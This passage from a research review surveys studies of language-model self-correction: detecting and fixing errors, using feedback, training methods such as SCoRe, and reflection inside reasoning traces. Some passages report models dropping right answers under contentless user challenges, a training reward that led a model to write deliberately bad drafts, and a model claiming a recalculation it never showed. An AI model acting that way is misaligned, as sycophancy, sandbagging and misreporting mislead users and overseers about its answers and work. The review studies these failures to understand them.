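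On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40%. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

For at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. Wu and colleagues therefore blame the context rather than the errors themselves. The text before a natural error makes that error likely, and the same text is still there when the model checks its work. The models were very small and specially trained, but the result is a reason to treat the 64.5% as a figure for planted errors only.

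Tsui made a similar check on models' own errors in mathematics and factual statements. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui takes this as a lower limit on the share of their own errors that models have the knowledge to catch. This limit may be slightly too high, because a model replying to a user attempts the question afresh and may be right by chance. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or failed to use it.

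### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) treat an error as a small disturbance in a model's activations. They multiply the matrices that describe how each step of generation passes the disturbance on, and use the product's spectral radius, ρ, to describe whether the disturbance eventually grows or dies away. Their main theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A second theorem is that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its strength κ, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). But this threshold is zero when ρ is 1 and negative when ρ is larger, so any word with any effect at all should remove a blind spot, which doesn't explain why "Wait" works better than "But". In the proof, they also derive that κ must be *below* the threshold,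 then conclude the opposite. They report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but the theory as it stands doesn't explain them.

### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

If a model is less critical of text marked as its own, one remedy is to show it the text without the conversation that produced it. This differs from Chain-of-Verification, which hides the draft during checking. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the remedy on ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong number or a contradiction. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions.

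The table shows the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, the share of planted errors that the model found, and the F1 score that combines them, all in per cent.

| Review | What the model sees | Reports that match | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | the work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | the whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
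| Fresh session with the request | the work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | the conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session was too small to rule out chance. Song had originally reported that this lead was significant too. The revised version leaves out one of the three runs of the single review, because Song could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs.

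Cross-Context Review suggests that asking for a second review in the same conversation mostly adds false alarms. Under every condition, the model missed more than 70% of the errors. The experiment does not measure the blind spot, because it never shows the model the same text both as its own and as somebody else's while keeping everything else unchanged. The model also has much less text to read in a fresh session, and the planted errors were not its own.

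### Finding the wrong step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding a mistake from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects. For four of the five tasks, people marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly on where it was. A program marked most of the solutions to the fifth task.

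Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo never got above 15%. Asking about each step separately helped GPT-4 find more mistakes, but across the models it also led to more false alarms on solutions without mistakes.

When Tyen and colleagues gave models the location of the mistake, accuracy improved on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right. They concluded that models fail to correct their reasoning because they can't find the mistakes. But marking the location also reveals that there is a mistake, which the model would otherwise have to notice itself. The marking is therefore outside feedback, like the stopping signal in the early experiments on revision.

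These models are old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when the prompt included a correct solution.

A hint about where an error lies is useful only if it is right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li asked three models to locate the errors in their own wrong solutions, then gave them those locations as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors, down from 26.8% without them, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 12.8%, down from 29.1%. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek did better with them, correcting eight of its 30 errors compared with five without.

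Li's figures also show that a model can correct an error without identifying it. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while GPT-3.5 labelled 82%, yet Claude's recovery rate was slightly higher. Claude probably solved some problems afresh and happened to get them right. GPT-3.5's 82% may not reflect much skill at detecting errors, because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

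### Replacing the error when the feedback is good

Once a model has detected an error in its answer, it still has to produce a better one. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this step under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, with the full solution if available, and wrote advice on what had gone wrong. A filter removed the answer from the advice. The model then tried again, up to ten attempts in all. Only wrong answers were revised, so the experiment could not spoil right ones.

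The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without thinking), Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off below what a model would have reached by using all the good advice.

Another model sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made at the end. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the questions, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate advice. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the share was about 72%, and it attributed most of the other errors to poor advice.

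On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to one or two options after being told repeatedly that these were wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, told only when its answer was wrong, reached about 86% on GPQA after ten attempts. If the questions had the usual four options, a model that tried a different one each time would have got every question right by the fourth attempt.

Accuracy rose when Jiang and colleagues forced the models to try something new. They drew 25 answers, discarded those that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy still fell short of the level that full use of the advice would have allowed. The models could therefore produce other answers but did not do so often enough without help.

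On trivia questions, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to use advice or had no fact to recall. Advice about the Boardwalk question might explain that the band came from Manchester and had two brothers in it. A model that never stored the link between Oasis and the club could still guess the band from those clues, but clues about an obscure subject might not be enough. Under Jiang and colleagues' categories, both cases would count as resistance to feedback. However, they found that Llama 3.3's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, had no consistent relation to how popular the subjects were. If missing facts caused most of the failures, the model should have done worse on rare subjects.

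Newer models need less help with planted errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers written by OpenAI's o3 and planted errors in them, such as a swapped name or reversed cause and effect. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The table shows the percentage of problems fixed, and the results for real conversations in which a user had complained.

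| Model and answers | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26 | 53 |

Gemini 3 Flash fixed most planted errors without any comment. It had an advantage, because it had planted the errors itself in separate sessions and the original text around them was sound. Comments still helped both models, and they helped Qwen3-8B more than Gemini 3 Flash on both kinds of error. The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because human checks agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether each problem was fixed.

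### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Li's "error depth hypothesis" offers another reason why a strong model may fail to replace a wrong answer. It holds that strong models make fewer errors, but their errors tend to be deeper, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. By this account, recalculating fixes an arithmetic slip but not a misreading, because the model reads the problem the same way again. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

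The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true recovery rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. Each model also classified its own errors, and the percentages reported for DeepSeek can't come from a total of 30, so Li may have had it classify only some of them. A strong model may have a low recovery rate simply because the problems it still gets wrong are the hardest ones.

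For facts, the closest equivalent of a deep error is a wrong association, like the one that leads a model to say Obama was born in Chicago. Asking the question again would probably bring up the same association.

### "Are you sure?"

A model can also give up a right answer because the request to reconsider suggests that it was wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user challenges a model's answer to a question. The challenges range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the user has a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees, but none gives evidence about the question. They changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a later test of the same kind.

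In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had models answer yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, then told them "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 58.8% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%, which means it also changed about two-thirds of its wrong answers. It therefore switched almost regardless of whether it had been right. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is trained to think before answering, abandoned 13.2% of its right answers and changed about 37% of its wrong ones. It could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but it started with so many more right answers that its accuracy still fell by 4.9 points.

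When the researchers repeated the challenge for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. They also decoded a provisional answer at each layer of Llama-3-8B and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." had very similar effects. A question that seems neutral to a person may therefore affect a small model like a denial.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which parts influenced the final answer most. The challenge tended to have more influence than the original question when a model dropped a right answer, and less when the model kept it. Repeating the question after the challenge reduced the failures, which fits the idea that models drop right answers because the challenge influences them more than the question does.

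### What a challenge does to newer models

A model may give a different answer when asked again, even if its first answer isn't challenged, because models sample their answers at random. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, account for this by replaying each conversation with and without the challenge. They tested 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, nine of them with thinking off or set to minimal.

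In a test on 240 short moral stories, the wording of a user's challenge affected each model differently. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without a challenge, but when the user only expressed doubt, the increase was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was larger after doubt (22 points) than after an opposite opinion (13 points). Claude Opus 5 showed almost no increase with either wording. A single revision prompt therefore can't show how readily a model changes its answers in general.

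The moral stories have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic questions about a short program. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the program again. It wrote out its calculations in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. At least 85% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. When the user stated a contrary opinion, the model gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

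Under the same challenge, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, giving up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any calculation. In one conversation, it said it had recalculated but showed no working and gave a new wrong value. The effect of a challenge therefore depends on whether it leads the model to redo the work. Sonnet 4.6 could do so because the prompt contained the whole program, but a model asked for a stored fact may have nothing to recalculate.

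Huang and Zhang also replaced each model's usual verdict on a moral story with one that it gave only occasionally. When the user challenged the replacement, nine of ten models tended to return to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user wrote. If factual answers behave the same way, revision will pull an unusual draft back towards the model's most common answer, much as voting does. That would help when the common answer is right, but hurt when the model recalls the correct fact only occasionally.

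### False alarms in the critique

A model can spoil a right answer without being challenged, by finding a problem that does not exist when it critiques its own work. *MatSciBench* (2025) analyzes revision by five models without trained thinking on its set of materials science questions. Revision improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model's critique identified a nonexistent problem. Confusion about facts or concepts accounted for only 6%, and the rest were mostly slips such as rounding too much or miscalculating.

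Some of the newest models do better. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a flaw in a computer simulation undermines a recommendation based on it. The task tests judgement about evidence in the prompt rather than recall of facts. Thirteen models made a choice and then reviewed it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and spoiled 10, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, for a gain of one point. Even among closely related models, the benefit of a review depends heavily on how many new errors it adds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by returning to sound recommendations they had wrongly rejected at first.

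### Which of these failures revision could mend

If a model has never stored a fact, a critique can at best get it to withdraw a wrong answer or infer the right one. Missing knowledge also weakens the critique itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, only one of which fixed a planted error. Gemini picked the correct answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without a comment, but 72.2% of the time when it needed one. So a model's critique is less reliable on the questions where its own answers most need correcting.

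In failed access, a model has what it needs to answer correctly but doesn't use it. Examples include errors that models correct after the word "Wait" and stored facts that they can't recall when asked directly. Revision might help with these failures, but the evidence for this comes mainly from planted errors in mathematics, where a model can recalculate the answer.

False alarms and needless changes of answer are failures of judgement that revision causes, so a better revision procedure could in principle prevent them. It could word the request neutrally, or accept a change only when the model gives a sound reason. On factual questions, this would protect right answers but would not supply a missing name.

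An experiment could separate missing knowledge from failed access by repeating Jiang and colleagues' test on WikiProfile's questions. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test would first establish which facts a model has stored. If good feedback corrected wrong answers far more often when the model had stored the fact than when it had not, most of the remaining failures on stored facts would be problems of access. If the two rates were similar, the feedback would probably be helping the model guess.

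## Models trained to revise, and reasoning models that revise while they think

Most experiments on revision use models that were not trained to revise, so the results may underestimate what revision can do. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) presented SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains a model to improve on its own first answer. Since then, developers have trained many reasoning models, which think at length before answering. This thinking often contains a draft answer, a check and sometimes a correction, so these models may already revise before anyone asks them to.

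### Why corrected examples are not enough

One way to teach revision is to train a model on wrong solutions followed by right ones. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model had not been trained to think before answering, but they prompted it to reason step by step. In a second prompt, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution.

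The researchers built two sets of examples. One contained cases where the model had corrected its own error, and the other paired wrong solutions with separate right solutions to the same problem. They also made a version of each set that included pairs of right solutions, so the model could learn when to leave an answer alone. The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The last two columns give percentages of all problems, not recovery and harm rates.

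| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired solutions | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired solutions and pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
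| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training only on successful corrections made the model change more correct answers to wrong ones, probably because the examples never showed a correct draft. Adding correct drafts fixed that, but in the fifth row the model stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeats it with few or no changes.

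They found a second problem, distribution shift. The examples contain errors the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. As training on paired solutions went on, the model got better at correcting the old errors and worse at correcting the errors it now made.

### Two stages and a reward for improvement

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This addresses distribution shift because the model trains on its current errors. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can earn full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow.

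SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by improving its drafts, so it has to learn to change them. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus:

bonus = *α* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the size of the bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used an *α* of 10 when they trained other models with SCoRe. With that value, the second answer scores 11 for correcting an error, 1 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

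A reward like this could teach a model to write bad drafts on purpose, since correcting an error earns far more than being right twice. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this happen while developing a related method. Kumar and colleagues' mathematics results show no sign of it, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. Second-answer accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.6% without the bonus, and to 61.4% without the first stage.

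### More repairs or fewer losses

Kumar and colleagues report that revision lowered a model's accuracy in mathematics by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The share of right answers that revision spoiled fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

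The fairest comparison is with the same model trained only to answer once, which got 61.8% of problems right. SCoRe's revised answers were better by 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, but SCoRe uses more computation because it writes two solutions.

But trained revision beat voting when both used the same number of solutions. Voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. By contrast, none of the prompted methods that Mirzaei tested on small models was significantly better than voting.

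SCoRe did increase the number of corrections on code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on the 164 problems in HumanEval. Revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, correcting 25 programs and breaking five. Without the training, the model corrected 13 and broke eight. Neither the mathematics nor the code result shows that training helps a model recall facts.

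### Methods that followed SCoRe

Several later methods try to give models more useful practice at correcting their answers. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that models rarely follow a wrong answer with a right one during ordinary reinforcement learning, so they have few examples of successful correction to learn from. Its method creates more of these examples for models that read images as well as text.

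Other methods train models to check their own solutions. *S²R* (2025) found that models asked to verify a solution tend to solve the problem again and compare the answers, so it trains them on checks that don't re-solve the problem. *PAG* (2025) trains one model to alternate between solving and checking. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) first trains a model on examples that alternate in this way, then uses reinforcement learning.

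Training a model to revise often improves its first answers too. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes this for models that were good at answering but bad at revising, and *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes it for models that write code to reproduce a chart. So a rise in final accuracy after such training isn't enough to show that the second pass is useful. The revised answers have to be better than the trained model's first answers, and preferably better than those of a model trained only to answer.

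More frequent correction isn't necessarily better either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods made models correct themselves often but left them less accurate on mathematics problems. It concludes that a model must also learn when not to correct itself.

### Trained revision on knowledge questions

Abbasloo and Cheng ran one of the few tests of trained revision on questions that depend partly on knowledge. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question and then argues against its answer in a separate context, even if the answer looks right. It then judges the argument and gives a final answer. Training rewards right first answers, right final answers and correct judgements, and penalises giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid objection.

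They compared this with SCoRe on nine sets of questions, including MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, far below the roughly 70% it reaches with full thinking, so its thinking was probably off or cut short. The table shows its first and final accuracy, in per cent.

| Questions | No extra training | SCoRe | Self-Disagreement |
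|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 81.2 → 74.7 | 82.7 → 78.1 | 82.5 → 82.4 |
| GPQA | 42.1 → 38.0 | 42.8 → 41.5 | 43.9 → 44.4 |
| Average of all nine sets | 53.3 → 50.0 | 55.3 → 53.2 | 55.6 → 55.9 |

Self-Disagreement stopped revision from making answers worse, but it barely improved on the first answers. On MMLU-Redux, where knowledge probably matters most, the final answers were no better than the first. The comparison puts SCoRe at a disadvantage, because it was trained with a plain request to look for errors but tested with a written counter-argument. MMLU-Redux and GPQA are also multiple-choice, so they don't test whether a model can produce a missing name.

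The training also made Qwen3-8B less likely to change its answer when challenged. In a separate test with 17 challengers, it kept a right answer against a wrong objection 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, but accepted a right objection 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained models identical first answers and objections, the average of these two rates was five points higher after training, so changing answers less often doesn't explain the whole improvement.

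A diffusion language model can draft several tokens at once and then edit them. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that training such a model on its own errors raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, whose questions require the model to produce an answer. The model also made fewer edits and wrote shorter outputs. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to fewer harmful edits, so the result isn't evidence that editing brought out facts missing from the draft.

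### Second looks inside the thinking

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers while they think. They collected 3,427 traces, or records of thinking, from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528.

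Another model read each trace and marked every line that contained a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues call these answers candidates, and they call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. A reflection confirms an answer if the candidates before and after it are both right or are the same wrong answer. It corrects an answer if a right candidate follows a wrong one, and spoils an answer if a wrong candidate follows a right one. It can also replace one wrong answer with another.

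More than 90% of reflections were confirmations, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrections. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in checks of both intermediate results and final answers. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 85–95% of these checks only confirmed earlier work. Both studies also found more reflection on easier problems.

These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because most candidates are already right. Across the five sets, final answers were 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, so reflection corrected nearly a fifth of its wrong first answers, after subtracting any right ones it made wrong. Reflection used about 3,300 of the model's 11,200 tokens per problem.

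The table breaks down Qwen3-8B's results, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a small model detected the first candidate answer and stopped the thinking there.

| Problems | First candidate | Final answer | Thinking stopped at first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 90.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
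| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.4 |

The gains look largest on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, but some of them may come from measurement error. Human checkers judged about 94% of 426 candidates correctly extracted, and a wrongly extracted candidate can make a right first answer look wrong. On these two sets, the model scored higher when stopped at its first candidate than the first-candidate figures suggest. Stopping there still lowered its score by three points or more on both sets, so reflection seems to correct some errors.

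### Learning from traces with more reflection

If reflection changes so few answers, it is unclear why training on long traces helps. Kang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B traces that reached the right answer and contained it more than six times. They made versions of each trace that stopped after different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth, and had the model finish each one with an answer. They then trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, using 28 million tokens each time.

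Models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first, even though the longer traces covered only about half as many problems. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and reflection for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways to solve the same problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed more (1.15 of 3.8 points), but better first candidates still accounted for most of the gain.

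A second experiment tested whether training on examples of correction teaches a model to correct its errors. The researchers used 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace that corrected an error and one that only confirmed right answers. Changing the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100% made almost no difference. Llama's accuracy was 26.9% when none of the traces corrected an error and 26.6% when all of them did. Its chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one was 5.0% and 5.3%, respectively.

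Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised first-candidate accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning left models poor at fixing wrong intermediate answers. Its method, which rewards separate segments of the thinking, raised average accuracy on mathematics by 0.5 to 4.1 points across three reasoning models, so better training may still make reflection more useful.

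### Stopping early

Kang and colleagues also used their findings to save computation. A small model predicts from the question whether reflection is likely to correct an error. If it isn't, thinking stops at the first candidate answer; otherwise, it stops at the third. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the number of tokens by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%. The loss ranged from 1.4 points on MATH-500 to 5.0 on AIME 2025, so stopping early can lower accuracy more on hard problems.

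### Errors at the start of the thinking

A wrong start can still affect a model's answer thousands of tokens later. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B attempt 60 contest problems 64 times each. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had each model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower.

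Hard problems make both answers more likely to be wrong, which could explain part of the link. The link remained when Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, but each group still covered a wide range, so they ran a more direct test. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Then they gave the model this text as its own first step and had it continue. The DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.5% with the altered solution and 94.8% with the unaltered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

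Natural errors did less damage in their benchmark LaBoR, which has 53 hard problems, each with a wrong first step written by the DeepSeek model. Most of the eight reasoning models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six problems, when made to continue from the wrong step. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The models also got many of these problems wrong when they started from scratch, so the smaller losses don't show that natural errors are easier to correct.

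### Correction within a single response

Models that haven't been trained to think before answering can also correct themselves partway through an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model introduced an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model then continued without being asked to check for errors. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models on grade-school mathematics.

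| Model | Trained thinking | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | no | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | yes | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 96.4 | 89.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most errors, while the other six models lost an average of 61.6 points. But Llama's 43.1% shows that the ability to recover doesn't depend entirely on trained thinking. Some corrections began with words such as "Wait", as in Tsui's experiments, while in others the model used the right value without comment. As in other experiments with planted errors, the results probably overstate how well models correct their own mistakes.

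QwQ recovered much less often when another model had written the start of the solution, with an accuracy of 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether QwQ checks the solution depends on the style of the text it continues. DeepSeek-R1 did almost equally well with either beginning.

### Asking a reasoning model to revise again

A separate request to revise may add less for a reasoning model because the model has already checked its answer several times, and any remaining errors are ones those checks missed. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on mathematics is 84.7%, so to gain from revision it would also have to correct wrong answers at more than 5.5 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

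Little direct evidence shows that revising helps outside tasks whose answers are easy to check. Rahmani and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to revise its answers five times on questions about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell from 18.3% to 16.7% when the model wrote its own answers and rose from 28.3% to 32.5% when it chose from a list. Stav and colleagues also found only a small gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on expert-level exam questions.

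Long thinking can also leave a model too little room to revise. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested SCoRe-style revision on reasoning models, with the full first attempt in the prompt. That attempt was so long that models often ran out of space while rewriting, even on easier problems. Leaving the earlier thinking out of the revision prompt avoids this, but the model may then solve the problem again instead of revising.

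### From mathematics to facts

The studies of reflection and planted errors described here all use mathematics. Thinking can also help a model recall facts, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from revising an answer. In the kings of Nepal example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right name without first settling on a wrong one. In other traces, it might propose a wrong name and then replace it.

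Researchers could distinguish these cases by applying Kang and colleagues' method to factual questions that a model gets right only with thinking. If the model's first candidate answer is usually right, the benefit comes from recalling related facts before answering. If the first candidate is often wrong, the model is recovering stored facts by revising as it thinks, and a separate revision prompt might do the same for a model that answers without thinking.

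Testing this on the strongest models of late 2026 would be harder. Kang and colleagues could read the full thinking of the strongest model in their study, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which dates from May 2025. Liao and colleagues point out that companies offering closed models generally don't let users insert a wrong step into the thinking. Outside researchers can still compare a closed model's answers before and after a revision prompt, but they can't run the same tests on the revisions inside its thinking.
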